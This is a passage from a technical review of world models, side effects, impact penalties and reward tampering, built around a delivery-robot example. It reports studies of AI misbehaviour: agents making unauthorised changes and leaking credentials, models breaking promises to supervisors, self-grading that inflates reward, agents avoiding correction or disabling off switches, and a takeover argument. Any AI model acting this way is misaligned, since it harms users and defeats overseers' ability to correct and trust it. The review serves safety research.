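(Strictly, it is an infimum, because the best $a$ may be arbitrarily close to zero.) The chosen plan's true distance exceeds the best plan's by at most twice this residual. In the example, the residual is 0 for the model that predicts 5, 6 and 7, and about 0.56 for the other model.

To compare models fairly, Lu and colleagues had every model score the same 128 candidate plans in each situation, and ran all the plans in a simulator. They took six combinations of model and task and trained each further with three methods. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the choice of plans improved by very different amounts. In two cases, one where a block had to be pushed into position and one where a cube had to be moved, the error fell by 23%. This closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and those a planner would make with the true outcomes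 on the block task, but only 8% on the cube task. The residual fell by 19% on the block task and 3% on the cube task.

Across the 18 cases, the improvement in choices had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the reduction in the residual and 0.61 with the reduction in squared error. With so few cases, the difference between these two correlations is uncertain. The measure the researchers chose in advance, how often the model ranks two plans correctly, had a correlation of 0.73.

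They also tried to reduce the harmful errors without changing how the models learn. Decision-aligned selection averages the scores from three separately trained copies of a model, after putting them on a common scale, and penalizes plans on which the copies disagree. It chose better than a single copy in 12 of 18 cases, and averaging without the penalty did so in 16. When the agent acted and replanned repeatedly, success on the block-pushing task rose from 89.6% to 92.0%, while a single copy with three times as many candidate plans reached only 89.3%. Over nine comparisons planned in advance, however, the average gain was half a percentage point. Averaging can't remove most of the errors, because copies trained in the same way share them.

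Computing the residual requires the true outcome of every candidate plan, just as computing decision-relevant error requires a list of relevant variables. Researchers can use both measures to explain a model's failures in a test environment, but an agent deciding what to do somewhere new has no direct access to either.

### Predicting more or less

If many errors are harmless, a designer might train a model on values alone. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) does this for agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed dataset. It treats any later state in a recorded sequence as a goal the agent was trying to reach. In the simplest version, a goal three steps away is worth $\gamma^3$, so the training targets require no separate value estimates. The model's predicted codes only have to give the right values and need not match the codes of the states that followed.

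Hu and Xu then trained the same system to match the next code. Its prediction error was between ten and a hundred million times smaller, but it planned no better on any of four datasets and much worse on some. Success fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one set of manipulation tasks, and from 79.2% to zero on a cube-moving task with camera images. On the cube task, the encoder had learned codes that were trivial to predict but useless for planning. Other systems that predict codes include safeguards against this collapse, but this one had none, so the comparison is weak evidence about well-built code predictors.

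Hu and Xu also compared their system, VPFlow, with three planners that do have safeguards, including TD-MPC2. All three failed completely on 12 of 13 image datasets. But those planners search over raw actions, while VPFlow searches over the random inputs to a policy that imitates the data, which keeps its plans close to familiar behaviour. When Hu and Xu made their own value-trained model search over raw actions, its average success fell from 52.1% to 10.0%, below the 28.0% it achieved without any search. Much of VPFlow's advantage over the other planners may therefore come from searching over the policy's inputs.

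*Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with a safeguard in place. In its value-shaped models, the distance between the codes for two states approximates the number of steps between those states. These models drop the prediction loss only for the encoder, because a separate network then learns to predict the next code. In some versions, the distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back.

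| What trains the encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next code, with a safeguard | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Values, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Values, directional distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Values and prediction, directional distance | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The value-shaped encoder with a directional distance did best everywhere, and adding the prediction loss made it worse. The advantage was clear only for small steps in the wall environment. Each maze result comes from 80 trials, so a nine-point difference could easily be chance. Destrade and colleagues expect prediction to cope better with random environments, where their way of learning values is biased, but they did not test this.

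The evidence on models that reconstruct whole images is also mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, neither Dreamer-v3, which reconstructs images, nor the revised bisimulation methods did best on every task.

The best argument for predicting more during training is that values are a poor training signal when data is scarce, which is why EfficientZero also predicts its next code. VPFlow is not a clear counterexample, because it learns values for a huge number of goals and so gets many training targets from each recorded sequence. Learning values for so many goals also takes far more information than a model for a single task needs. Rewards for reaching each possible state form a spanning set, which would single out the true transition table in a finite world, though VPFlow is less tightly constrained because it learns only approximate values from the behaviour in its data.

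How much a model should predict therefore depends partly on which tasks might come later. VPFlow can plan for a new goal if the goal is a state to reach. It cannot use its values to score a task such as reaching the door without entering the study, because they depend on the distance to the door and not on what the robot passes on the way. A model that also predicted which rooms the robot would enter could handle that task without further training.

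## What happens to things the model leaves out?

The delivery robot earns 1 for reaching the door and nothing for sparing the vase, so it can plan well with a model that merges "vase intact" with "vase broken". *Proper Value Equivalence* allows such a model to predict anything about the vase. The robot takes the 3-step route, worth 0.81, instead of the 4-step route, worth 0.729. This choice breaks the vase but has no regret as measured by the robot's reward.

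### Two causes of the damage

The reward does not depend on whether the vase breaks, and the model cannot predict that it will, so fixing only one of these problems does not protect the vase.

Suppose we give the robot a full model of the house but keep the same reward. The robot now predicts that the short route will break the vase. This prediction changes neither route's value, so the robot still takes the short route.

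Now suppose we subtract 0.5 from the reward for breaking the vase, but leave the vase out of the model. The robot breaks it on the second step, so the short route is really worth $0.81-0.9\times0.5=0.36$. But no state in the model records a broken vase, so the planner never counts the penalty and still values the route at 0.81.

| | Reward ignores the vase | Reward subtracts 0.5 for breaking it |
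|---|---|---|
| Model omits the vase | Short route, vase breaks | Short route, vase breaks |
| Model includes the vase | Short route, vase breaks | Long route, vase survives |

With both fixes in place, any penalty above 0.09 is enough to make the robot take the long route.

A robot that learns its rewards from experience will notice the penalty, but with a small model it may put the penalty in the wrong place. The five-state model from bisimulation merges S1, the square just before the vase, with L2, a square on the long route. If the robot has visited the two equally often, it learns an average penalty of 0.25 for both. The short route seems to be worth 0.585 and the long route 0.527, so the robot still takes the short route past the vase. It has to split the merged state before the penalty can steer it away from the vase, and by then it has broken some vases.

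A model can also avoid the damage without containing a vase, if it simply treats the step from S1 as costing 0.5. This works until somebody moves the vase. (A camera that scores the deliveries is a different case, because what happens to it can affect the reward.)

### Why neglected things tend to get worse

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) also used a robot and a vase to introduce the problem of negative side effects. They argue that an objective covering one part of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the robot breaks the vase even though the short route is better by less than 0.01. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the environment may reflect what people want.

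Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that damage to omitted things becomes systematic when the things people care about compete for resources. If the agent were merely indifferent to what it leaves out, the damage would be left to chance. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a shared constraint limits the total. The robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. If the world settles at the proxy's optimum, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts, and raise its score.

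Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with little of either, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
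|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, then does more harm than good. A weaker optimiser that stopped halfway would have left everyone better off.

The loss is small here because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a fixed proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns.

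The result depends on the assumption that every attribute competes with the others. The vase competes because avoiding it adds one step to the robot's route. If the two routes were equally long, the reward would give the robot no reason to prefer the route that breaks the vase.

The theorem is about the objective, and it assumes that the robot reaches the proxy's optimum by whatever means. A better model can help it do so. A robot that knows how heavy the vase is, for example, might use it to prop open a door. Adding omitted things to the model but not to the reward can therefore make the outcome worse.

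Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. But the robot then has to know which attributes to hold constant, which they acknowledge is hard when the set is large and unknown.

### Penalising impact

An impact penalty is meant to protect things the designer has not listed. The obvious version penalises any difference between the present state and the starting state, but Amodei and colleagues point out that this would make an agent resist changes caused by people or nature. The penalty also depends on how the agent represents the world. A spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, and if the model represents an intact vase and a broken one as the same state, breaking the vase counts as no change.

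Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the options that an action removes. Let $R(x;y)$ be the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from state $x$ to state $y$. (They also use a discounted version, which is lower for states that take longer to reach.) If the agent is in state $s$ and would otherwise have been in a baseline state $s'$, its impact is

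$$d(s;s')=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all states. The agent's reward is then $r-\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot can also drive backwards, so it can reach all seven positions without breaking the vase by going the long way round. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 14 states. Breaking it removes the seven states with an intact vase, so $d=0.5$, while the long route removes none. With any $\beta$ above 0.18, the robot leaves the vase intact. With two vases, breaking both would remove three quarters of the states, so the penalty grows with the damage.

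The choice of baseline strongly affects the agent's behaviour. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner. An agent that compares the present with the starting state takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If its baseline is a world where it never acted, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it will break. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had skipped that action.

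This baseline also misses some side effects. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, and the agent learns the optimal action values $Q_i$ for each. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the new reward is

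$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that begins with the vase intact. Just before the robot breaks it, doing nothing is worth 10 under this reward and going forward is worth 1. The fraction is therefore 0.9, and any $\lambda$ above 0.1 makes the long route better.

AUP penalises increases in an agent's ability to achieve other goals as well as decreases. If it penalised only decreases, an agent could disable its off switch without penalty, because staying on makes it better able to achieve nearly every goal.

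The auxiliary rewards don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues drew them at random in small gridworlds, and five were enough to prevent side effects, probably because an irreversible change affects many goals at once. But when $\lambda$ was above 1, the agents never finished their task.

### What caution demands of the model

Neither penalty works if the model omits the vase. If intact and broken are the same state in the model, breaking the vase makes no state unreachable. Random auxiliary rewards don't help either, because a reward defined on the merged states has the same value whether the vase is intact or not.

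Both penalties also require the agent to predict what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator for this. Turner and colleagues tested one version of AUP with a perfect model and another that learned its action values without a model. The version with the model passed all five tests, but the version without it failed the off-switch test because it compared only single steps, and the agent could disable the switch one step before it would have been shut down.

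Bisimulation groups the 14 states of the delivery robot's house into five blocks for the original reward and seven if breaking the vase carries a penalty. If the model must also support the auxiliary reward for an intact vase, it needs 11 blocks, because the vase now matters in every position.

In the earlier world with 10 states and 4 actions, a main task and eight independent auxiliary goals generally rule out every model except the true one. An agent that protects itself against that many unknown objectives must either learn the true model or store the action values for every goal.

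Relative reachability is even more demanding because it treats every state as a goal, so the agent must compute reachability for every pair of states. There are 196 pairs in the robot's house and 4,624 in the Four Rooms grid. AUP lets the designer choose fewer goals, but then it protects only what those goals depend on.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, die and spread on a grid. Its developers thought the two penalties needed more research before they could work in environments with so many states.

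In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP there with a single auxiliary reward. They trained an encoder to compress observations from random exploration into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent's task was to create grey cells or remove red ones, and they measured how much it disturbed green cells, which its task reward ignored. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning method with no impact penalty.

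| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 27.8% | Higher than PPO |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Summarising the screen in one number therefore helped protect green cells, though not reliably, without anyone telling the agent to protect them. Encoders with more dimensions usually led to more side effects, apparently because the agent had more trouble learning accurate values for the rewards based on them. The agents were also trained and tested on the same small sets of levels.

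*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), a paper on AI policy, describes impact penalties as limited to relatively simple settings such as gridworlds, since they require an agent to observe the full state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's action values with arbitrary scoring functions. This removes the need to learn a value function for each auxiliary goal, but a scoring function must still take the vase into account. The method also adjusts $\lambda$ during use to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

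### Side effects in current AI agents

Language-model agents now cause side effects in email accounts and file systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks, such as moving a meeting or replying to a customer. In 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent made a change the user had not authorised. Many of these changes followed ambiguous requests, where the test counted any change as a violation unless the agent had first asked what the user meant. When the ambiguous tasks are excluded, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

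Coding agents have more ways to do damage. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks. In one task, the user asked only for a database migration, but all four agent-model combinations shown in the paper leaked production credentials.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the highest rate, in *VeriHarm-Bench*. One of their tasks asks for a script that appends one file to another and can safely run twice. An agent met the requirement to run safely twice by emptying the source file. Four strong agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but on 58.2% of tasks they succeeded and also caused the harm in question. Chen and colleagues had searched for small changes to the instructions that led weaker agents to do damage, and kept the 150 best cases. The result therefore shows that a high success rate can hide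 frequent harm, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Do these agents know what they are breaking?

A language model's training text says a great deal about vases, backups and calendars, so the model probably represents at least some of what happens when they break or disappear. If an agent built on a language model causes damage, the gap may be in its objective rather than its model.

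*ManagerBench* (2025) supports this. It gave language models choices between achieving an operational goal and avoiding harm, and many chose the harmful option even though they recognised the harm in it. When asked to compare the harm in each pair of options on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and lower numbers mean that the option favouring the goal is more harmful, the models gave averages from 1.07 to 2.99, compared with 2.14 for people.

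Changing an agent's instructions can also change its behaviour without changing the information in its model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code matched tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorised to do. It went beyond the task in 0.0% of cases with the statement and 17.1% without it. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling three models to confirm actions before taking them reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% without making the models larger, but they also achieved the user's goal 13–17 percentage points less often.

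*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence. In one task, an agent has to book a spa session for a woman named Mei. According to one page, the hot tub is 40 °C, and according to another, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself, so the agent has to combine them.

General-purpose models such as Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 took the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1–22.0%. The agents had nearly always opened the page containing the decisive fact, and they flagged the harm when asked about the same pages. One DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning in 81–87% of its harmful runs, then confirmed the booking anyway.

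These agents represented the information but did not use it in their decisions, which is a third possible cause of damage. The robot's house does not show this cause because the robot's planner uses everything in its model. The failure does not necessarily mean that the agents care too little about harm. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits, the agents again often did not act on facts on the screen, though safety facts influenced them somewhat more than budgets did. Claude and GPT models took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations did so partly by leaving many harmless bookings unfinished.

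The world model may still be at fault in smaller agents. An agent may know from its training that vases break but not what an unfamiliar command will delete. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found that small open models delete things without asking and repeat actions they should take only once. Training on examples with declared effects, such as "read" or "destructive", greatly improved their success on tasks. But the habit of asking before an irreversible action carried over only partly to new tools, because the models had tied it to the names of the old ones. Labelling the new tools with their effects helped only a little, so missing information was not the only problem.

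## Must an agent that maximises reward model where its reward comes from?

The delivery robot can leave the vase out of its model because nothing that happens to the vase affects its reward. A camera that scores its deliveries does affect its reward. Suppose the camera points at the door, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when a program finds a parcel in the image. The robot could predict this reward with a parcel model, in which it earns the reward when the parcel reaches the door, or with a camera model, in which it earns the reward when the camera detects a parcel there.

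The two models agree about how everything in the house moves, so a policy's values differ only through the predicted rewards:

$$v_\pi^{\text{camera}}(s)-v_\pi^{\text{parcel}}(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(r_t^{\text{camera}}-r_t^{\text{parcel}}\big)\Big].$$

While the camera works, it reports a parcel exactly when one arrives, so every term in the sum is zero. The models are therefore value equivalent for every policy that leaves the camera alone, starting from any state where nobody has interfered with it. Both models assign the short route a value of 0.81 and the long route a value of 0.729.

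If a photograph of a delivered parcel sits on a shelf at the fork, the robot can pick it up in one step and hold it in front of the lens in the next, which ends the run with a reward of 1. This policy has a value of 0.9 in the camera model and 0 in the parcel model. A robot that plans with the parcel model will deliver the parcel, as its designer wanted, but will have a normalised regret of 10%, measured by the reward it receives.

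An agent therefore has to track the reward process only if some of the policies it must evaluate alter that process. Even then, an error may not affect its choice. If using the photograph took five steps, it would be worth 0.656, and the short route would be optimal under both models. With the two-step photograph, the parcel model is wrong about the only optimal policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* describes this danger, which arises when a designer leaves a policy out of the required set.

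The robot still doesn't need to understand why holding up the photograph produces reward. A model with no camera in it could represent holding up the photograph as another kind of delivery and give every policy the right value. That model would fail if somebody moved the camera, so a robot that has to cope with such changes needs to know more about what causes its reward.

If the robot has never touched the photograph, the parcel and camera models also fit its experience equally well. Whether it learns about the camera then depends on how it generalises and whether it experiments.

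### When tampering pays

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses an idealised agent that has a "delusion box", which can rewrite the agent's observations before they reach it. If the agent maximises reward, it will program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step.

The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives this a probability $p$, and would earn an average of $\bar r$ per step without using the box in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, even if worlds without a box always pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box once

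$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r=0.5$, the threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to reach it.

Changing the agent's objective doesn't necessarily help. An agent that seeks to predict its observations would use the box to make them predictable, and one that seeks a particular observation would use the box to produce it. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the world that the agent is trying to learn about.

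*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. The robot would tamper with the function by rewriting the program that scores the images, and with the inputs by holding up the photograph. The paper studies both with diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to tamper only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions through the reward process to its reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the agent has a reason to tamper, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

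In one example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. One remedy is to have the agent judge predicted futures by its present reward function, so that rewriting the function doesn't make a future look better. However, if the agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its present reward function would also guide its later actions. The agent then accepts the correction and collects diamonds. In this case, leaving part of the reward process out of its planning makes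 the agent safer.

The photograph problem has a different remedy, which is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image. A robot that holds up the photograph still believes that the parcel is in its hands, so it earns nothing. But the robot then needs a model that represents the parcel separately from the image. A model trained only to predict the image-based reward could merge "parcel at the door" with "photograph in front of the lens", since both end the run with a reward of 1. The reward function would then have no belief about the parcel to read. Everitt and colleagues accept that the remedy works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs and if observations sometimes reveal how the task is going.

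### Would an agent test the camera?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would come to consider the camera model and act on it. If people send a reward when something satisfies them, the agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. Cohen restates the paper's six assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

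1. The agent is at least as good as a person at generating hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal.
4. It can cheaply test that hypothesis against the intended one.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
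6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

Cohen concludes that such an agent, planning over the long term, would cause everyone to die. The last two assumptions are meant to show that it could secure control of its reward against human opposition. The first four are enough to imply that it would investigate where the reward comes from.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends heavily on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the robot has 300 steps, does not discount rewards, and starts again at the fork with a new parcel after each attempt. It can make 100 honest deliveries. If it tries the photograph first and the camera model is right, it can keep using the photograph and earn 150. If the parcel model is right, it loses two steps and has time for 99 deliveries. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the robot gives the camera model a probability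 above 2%. With only six steps, honest deliveries earn 2, while testing first earns 3 if the camera model is right and 1 if the parcel model is right, so the probability would have to exceed 50%.

Cohen agrees that a short planning horizon casts serious doubt on the assumption that the agent loses little by running tests. An agent that stops learning can't run them. The assumption that the agent isn't strongly biased toward one explanation of its reward can also fail. If an agent has only played chess, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer's memory cells. Cohen expects most economically useful agents to model the real world, where this bias would be weaker.

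Cohen also disputes the analysis by Everitt and colleagues, arguing that a model-based agent with a known reward function need not model that function as something it could change, so only tampering with the function's inputs remains a problem. Cohen adds that the belief-based remedy for input tampering requires a known environment, so designers would have to write a perfect world model by hand. Everitt and colleagues think a learned model could be enough if its beliefs track the task.

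### Does reward become the goal?

These arguments are all about agents that choose actions for the reward they expect. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doubts that training usually produces such agents. The essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If the robot was attending to the parcel and the door when its reward arrived, it becomes more likely to attend to them and deliver again. The robot doesn't need to represent the reward for this to happen.

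Suppose the robot later learns what the camera does. Training has never rewarded it for thinking about the camera, so on Turner's account it would not cover the lens to get reward. It might even avoid doing so, because the resulting reward would train it to cover lenses instead of delivering parcels.

Some learning methods are mathematically guaranteed to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that these guarantees require far more exploration than real agents do. Ring and Orseau's agent, by contrast, has already learned about the delusion box.

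Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as parcels at doors. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. The Sokoban networks fit this view, since their plans leave out the move penalty that was part of their reward.

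Cohen argues that an agent can't earn high rewards across many unfamiliar tasks without trying to earn them. Suppose it plays one new video game after another, 50 times each. It has to use the reward from early attempts to work out what counts as success, then aim for that. Once it has learned this strategy, it would at least consider using it elsewhere. Cohen also rejects comparisons with people who don't devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward systems, because people have innate drives as well as learned ones.

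The video-game argument is good evidence that a versatile agent must predict which outcomes are rewarded. It's weaker evidence that the agent must model the device that delivers the reward, since it could use a different version of the parcel model for each game. Modelling the device also doesn't make reward the agent's goal. A robot that cares about deliveries might study the camera to make sure it gets credit for them. *Two notions of a goal*, an online post on this dispute, distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the measure of success that shapes its learning. The camera's report could be the measure of success without being what the robot aims for.

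Turner accepts that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward, because such thinking would help with all of them. Turner had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, and the most relevant evidence now comes from models trained this way.

### Inflating a grade without a model

Experiments on small language models show that an agent can learn to control its reward in a very simple way. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded their answers, but only an external score determined the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples.

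When Llama's own grades set its reward on a summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05. When an external score set the reward and the model gave no grades, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since the average grade exceeded accuracy by 0.55 even when it did not determine the reward, compared with 0.92 when it did.

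Africa and Ting also prove that manipulation is the best policy if it is always available, always earns the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most $r < 1$ per step. Taking an honest step first then loses at least $1-r$ in reward. But the language models didn't need to represent any of this. Training made high grades more likely whenever they brought high rewards, so the models could have learned "always give a high grade" as a habit that, like "turn left", contains almost no information about why it works.

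### Do language models represent their graders?

A stricter test is to change what a model believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents about the program that grades the model's work. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. Another copy's documents had these preferences swapped.

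The conflict between authorities matters because a model that learned only that graders like double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and adopt them to please users. The documents also did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate a description.

Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly on average, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader had much less effect. Højmark and colleagues then set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40%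 and 24%.

They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The gaps below show how much more often a model made a choice when it believed the grader preferred that choice.

| Model and choice | Gap before further training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| o3, from early to late checkpoint: breaking the promise | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat: coding style | 33 points | 86 points |
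| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat: coding style | 2 points | 15 points |

A model could learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without otherwise adapting its behaviour to its grader. The results for coding style suggest the training had a broader effect, because neither style is a way of cheating. The effect on Kimi K2.5 was much weaker, and Redwood thought this model had also learned the cheating less thoroughly.

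These results are good evidence that the models use beliefs about graders when they act. But the researchers supplied those beliefs, so the results don't show how accurately the models represented the process that trained them. They also don't show whether the models value a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues note in their summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that a model can also reason about oversight and then ignore what the grader wants.

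Telling a model what its grader prefers would be a less reliable test, because the model may recognise the set-up. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often knew when it was in an alignment evaluation. Recognising a test requires some model of where the task came from, but not an interest in reward.

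Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from inside Anthropic's models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented more and less exploitable environments differently, and that this difference grew during training. Steering the network's activity against its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is the most direct evidence that such a representation helps a model earn reward, though it doesn't rule out that a model without one could do as well.

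Some models also look for information about the reward process. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal details of a task's hidden tests. This resembles the low-effort experiment in Cohen and colleagues' argument, in a setting where the model could learn from its submissions.

Much of this behaviour has a less dramatic explanation. A contributor to the online discussion *models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that any capable language model will reason about what real process produced its input. Pretraining could also teach a model what graders are before it receives any reward. Reinforcement learning may therefore increase the model's use of knowledge it already had.

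### Shortening the horizon

Designers concerned about what an agent does with a model of its reward can change which plans training strengthens. *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of each action. The approval reflects how much the overseer thinks the action will help later, so the agent can still learn useful first steps.

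In the robot's house, picking up the photograph earns no immediate reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen that action because a reward follows one step later. Under MONA, training strengthens it only if the overseer approves, and an overseer who wants deliveries has no reason to approve. But if the robot is already holding the photograph in front of the camera, pressing it to the lens still earns an immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because they consider single-step reward hacking easier to address than multi-step plans.

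A robot trained with MONA could know exactly how the photograph would fool the camera without having learned a habit of fetching the photograph. MONA also gives the agent a new reason to model part of its reward process, because predicting what the overseer will approve of helps it earn reward.
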